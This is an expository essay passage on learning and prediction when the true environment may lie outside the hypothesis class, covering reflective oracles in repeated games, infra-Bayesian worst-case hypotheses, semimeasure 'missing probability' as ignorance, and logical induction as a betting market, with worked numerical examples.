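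If the other components still give a 1 a probability of 0.9 at the next step, the oracle has no correct definite answer. A definite yes would make $C$ print 0 and lower the mixture's probability for a 1 to 0.43, while a definite no would make $C$ print 1 and raise it to 0.95. The oracle therefore answers yes with probability 0.86. $C$ is now partly random, printing a 1 with probability 0.14, and the mixture's probability for a 1 is exactly 1/2. Because $C$ is one of the components, the mixture's regret relative to it never exceeds 3.3 bits.

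The class also contains best responses. Let $V_h$ and $V_t$ be the values of choosing heads and tails, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program can print 1 with probability $(V_h-V_t+1)/2$, and the player can ask the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If $V_h=0.6$ and $V_t=0.4$, the probability is 0.6 and the player chooses heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the player's choice random too. This is how players who only maximise their expected score randomise in matching pennies.

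### What the oracle achieves

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can produce guesses at its answers that converge to the right ones. Their program lists the first $k$ questions and tries out tables of rounded answers. It runs the programs those questions are about for $k$ steps and discards any table that the results already contradict. It then adds another question, uses finer rounding, and goes back to an earlier table whenever it gets stuck. Each $k$ has only finitely many tables, so the choice for that $k$ eventually stops changing. It follows that a reflective oracle cannot generally serve as a halting oracle, since its random answers leave out information needed to decide whether a program halts.

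Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies when players know which game they are playing, but when they don't, a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. They win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds, respectively. Either could win every round by switching strategy, but both start out nearly certain that any deviation will bring them no reward ever again, so neither tries one. Thompson sampling makes players explore enough to correct such beliefs. Leike and colleagues prove that players who use it converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know the game at first.

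Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, say that it did not correctly formulate or fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players. To supply the missing proof, they construct one strategy in the class that dominates all the others, and let every player use it as their belief about each opponent. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next few rounds then come close to choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

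They also explain that Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out because their class violates the theorem's condition about deterministic strategies. A strategy can use the oracle at step $t$ to do the opposite of what the $t$th program would do. Any deterministic strategy in the class appears on the list of programs. If it is number 500, at step 500 it makes a move that the contrary strategy gives probability 0.

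Players in this theory still treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. Its hypotheses describe whole universes that include the predictor, which forecasts its own actions along with everything else. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct predictors of this kind that have a grain of truth over a class containing all computable universes.

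A predictor of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about others. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma pays 3 points each and mutual defection 1 point each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the player expects the opponent to make the same choice with probability 0.9, whichever choice it is, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 points and defecting 1.4. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever this probability is above 5/7. Meulemans and colleagues show that a prior favouring simple universes always creates some such link between an agent and its surroundings, since a universe with similar agents takes less code to describe. They prove that these players converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each does the best it can given its beliefs about such links. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether a player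 should judge a choice by what it indicates about others or by what it causes, and the convergence theorem does not settle this.

All these results depend on the players sharing one oracle. Suppose two players win if their choices match, and each plays whichever side of a coin the other is more likely to play. One reflective oracle can report that both play heads and another that both play tails, and each report is self-consistent. If each player uses a different one of these oracles, one plays heads, the other plays tails, and both predict wrongly. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

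The approach also still assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment must belong to the class. The class now consists of every environment that a program can compute with the oracle's help. This change removes the special difficulty with other predictors, but it does not help with a source that is uncomputable for some other reason.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed another approach, *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed. They described it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted as Diffractor and Vanessa. They want guarantees that require only some property of the environment to be easy to compute, such as every other bit being 0, rather than the environment itself.

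A hypothesis in this approach is a set of measures. "Every even-numbered bit is 0" becomes the set $H$ of all measures that give this statement probability 1, whatever they say about the odd-numbered bits. $H$ includes uncomputable measures and measures under which the odd bits depend on the player's forecasts in some hostile way. The set is also *convex*, which means that it contains every average of its members. The player judges a policy $\pi$ by its expected payoff under the worst member:

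$$V_H(\pi)=\min_{\mu\in H}\mathbf{E}_\mu[\text{payoff of }\pi]$$

Suppose a player can stake up to 1 point on each of 10,000 bits at even odds. Staking a point on 0 at every even place earns 5,000 points under every measure in $H$. Any stake at an odd place loses under some measure in $H$, so the best policy is to stake nothing there, and 5,000 points is the most that any policy can guarantee.

One could instead average over the set and use the resulting single measure. Daniel Filan asked Kosoy about this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). She answered in part that an average over an infinite-dimensional set is hard to define. Any particular choice of average also introduces beliefs that the player doesn't have. If the average makes the odd bits fair coin tosses, for instance, the player will accept any bet on them at slightly better than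 even odds, even from someone who already knows the bits.

### A floor under the payoff instead of convergence

A player can still learn by giving prior weights to several such hypotheses. Let $w_i$ be the weight of $H_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $V_i^*$ be the most that any policy can guarantee under $H_i$. The player chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest weighted sum $\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$. Suppose that some policy comes within $\delta$ points of $V_i^*$ under every hypothesis. The weighted shortfall of the chosen policy is then at most $\delta$ too, and since no shortfall can be negative,

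$$V_i(\pi)\;\ge\;V_i^*-\frac{\delta}{w_i}$$

For example, suppose a player gives "every even bit is 0" a weight of 0.01 and "every even bit is 1" a weight of 0.99. A policy that skips the first even bit and then bets that later even bits will equal it earns 4,999 points under both hypotheses, so $\delta=1$. If the even bits are 0, the chosen policy therefore has an expected payoff of at least 4,900 points, even though the player thought this unlikely.

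This floor replaces Solomonoff's convergence theorem. The player's forecasts of the odd bits need not converge, and there may be no single forecast. The true process must still belong to one of the sets, but a short description can now specify a set with uncountably many members, most of which no program can compute.

The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues implies that the normalized universal distribution also learns that the even bits are 0, but it covers only predictions that are always right. A set can just as easily express that each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.95, given any past. Betting one point on 0 for each even bit then has an expected payoff of at least 4,500 points over the 10,000 bits.

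Updating a set of measures on new data takes some care. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, a player sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the *copy* environment, the player gets 1 point for naming the side that landed and nothing otherwise. In the *reverse* environment, if the coin lands tails, the player gets half a point whatever the player says. If it lands heads, saying "tails" earns 1 point and saying "heads" earns nothing. The player doesn't know which environment is real and has no probabilities for them. When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" is clearly right, since it helps in one environment and does no harm in the other. The expected payoffs before the toss then depend on what the player plans to say if the coin lands heads.

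| If the coin lands heads, say | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better of these plans is to say "tails" whatever happens. But suppose the coin lands heads and the player updates each environment separately. Each word then earns 1 point in one environment and nothing in the other, so the two look equally good, and the player no longer has a reason to follow the plan. To keep that reason, the player must remember that the tails branch was worth 0.5 in the copy environment and only 0.25 in the reverse one. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach to each measure a number that records the expected payoff from branches that did not occur. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies this extra term as what distinguishes infra-Bayesian hypotheses from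 *credal sets*, the convex sets of probability distributions used in older theories of imprecise probability.

### The price of caution

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes a credal set for the colour of a ball as an interval of probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the ball is red, and a cautious trader puts the probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6. She will pay at most $40 for the ticket and will sell one for no less than $60. If half the balls are red and someone offers her tickets at $45, she passes up an average gain of $5 on each.

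The same thing happens in the game with 10,000 bits if the odd bits are 1 nine times out of ten. A player whose only hypothesis is $H$ never bets on those bits and earns 5,000 points. A player who also bets one point on 1 at every odd position earns about 9,000.

The player can recover most of the difference by adding a more specific hypothesis, under which each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.9 and the even bits are still 0. On the 5,000 odd bits, the player has to choose between staking a point on 1 and staking nothing. The bound for two experts under absolute loss, suitably rescaled, shows that some policy scores within 83 points of the better choice on every sequence. If the player gives the two hypotheses equal weight, the chosen policy's guarantee is therefore at most 166 points below the best possible under each. The guarantee is at least 8,834 points if the specific hypothesis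 is right, and at least 4,834 if only $H$ is. Caution loses many points mainly when no hypothesis in the prior describes a regularity that the player could have used.

Very large sets make the assumption easy to satisfy but the guarantee useless. The set of all measures contains the true process, but under its worst member every bet loses, so the player never bets. Kosoy and Appel call the imagined adversary that picks the worst member "Murphy", and point out that a player who is not actually facing an adversary will do better than the guaranteed minimum. That is true of a fixed policy, but a player who expects the worst may choose a policy that gives up large and likely gains, as the trader does.

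### Missing probability as ignorance

The universal distribution already contains something like a set of measures. Researchers studying agents such as AIXI usually interpret the missing probability of a semimeasure as the chance that the interaction ends, meaning that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider it equally natural to interpret this probability as ignorance about what comes next.

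The toy machine assigns probabilities of 5/8 to a 1 and 1/8 to a 0 for the first bit. The missing quarter could then belong to either value, so the probability of a 1 lies between 5/8 and 7/8, and that of a 0 between 1/8 and 3/8. Normalising would instead fix them at 5/6 and 1/6.

This reading also removes the sure loss that a forecaster suffers by treating 5/8 and 1/8 as fair prices. She would buy a one-dollar ticket on 1 for up to 62.5 cents but sell one for no less than 87.5 cents. For a ticket on 0, her buying price would be at most 12.5 cents and her selling price at least 37.5 cents. An opponent who buys both tickets from her pays at least $1.25 and collects only a dollar.

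Wyeth and Hutter evaluate policies with the *Choquet integral*, a kind of average that can handle missing probability. For these semimeasures, it equals the lowest expected value over all the measures consistent with the ignorance, so it agrees with the worst-case rule of infra-Bayesianism. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, it also gives the same values as the death reading, because the worst possible continuation is an endless run of zero rewards.

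The two readings give different values when the smallest possible reward is above 0. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can take a safe action that earns 1 or a risky one that earns 2, and rewards at successive steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each time the agent takes the risky action, half the remaining probability goes missing. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, and 1 is the lowest possible reward, the worst case is a reward of 1 from then on, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3. The agent therefore prefers to play safe if it interprets missing probability as death, and to take the risk if it interprets it as ignorance.

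Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate the resulting values from below in cases where it generally cannot under the death reading. But they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and suggest that one might look for a well-founded way to normalise instead.

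This is a much smaller change than infra-Bayesianism. Missing probability comes from programs that stop printing and has little to do with how well the remaining programs describe the world. A mixture of two coins has no missing probability, so the observer whose confidence kept switching between two wrong coins would have had no warning under this reading.

### A market that no efficient trader can beat

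Logical induction drops the requirement that any hypothesis be true. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016) for a different kind of uncertainty. Someone may know all the axioms of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a particular statement follows from them, because working it out would take too long. The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities as it computes for longer.

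*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with share prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the algorithm gives the statement a probability of 50 per cent today, anyone can buy or sell shares in it for 50 cents. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it over time. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute it grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

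Many sensible properties follow from this condition. For example, the prices of a statement and its negation must come to add up to a dollar, because otherwise a trader could repeat, every day and without limit, the kind of sure gain that de Finetti described. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), the criterion values a trader's shares in every "propositionally consistent world", roughly every way of assigning true and false that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what has been proved so far. In each such world, exactly one of the two shares is worth a dollar, so the trader doesn't have to wait for a proof, and the gain counts even if nobody can ever prove or refute the statement.

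The same reasoning covers statements that look random to anyone with limited time, such as the claims that various very distant decimal digits of π are 7. If about a tenth of these claims are true and no efficient method can identify which ones, a price that stayed at 30 cents would let a trader sell a share in each claim and gain 20 cents on average. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents until the algorithm has had time to compute the digits.

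Unlike $M$, a logical inductor is computable. Putnam's argument still applies to it, so there are statements it cannot predict, but it meets its own criterion despite them. One example is the statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. A price clearly below 50 cents would make the statement true and its shares underpriced, while a price clearly above would make it false and the shares worthless, so the price ends up very close to 50 cents. The criterion considers only traders whose orders change gradually as prices change, so none of them can make unlimited money from the tiny gap that remains.

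The condition does not require a list of hypotheses that contains the truth. Garrabrant and colleagues also claim that logical inductors perform universal empirical induction if they have enough time to compute. Kosoy and Appel note that a generalisation of logical induction can learn partial regularities such as "every other bit is a 0", whatever measure generates the rest of the data.

The algorithm instead needs a reliable supply of proofs to settle the bets, and much more computing time than the traders it has to withstand. Its guarantee also concerns only the long run. The criterion allows a trader to make a million dollars at the algorithm's expense, as long as the profits eventually stop growing, however long that takes.
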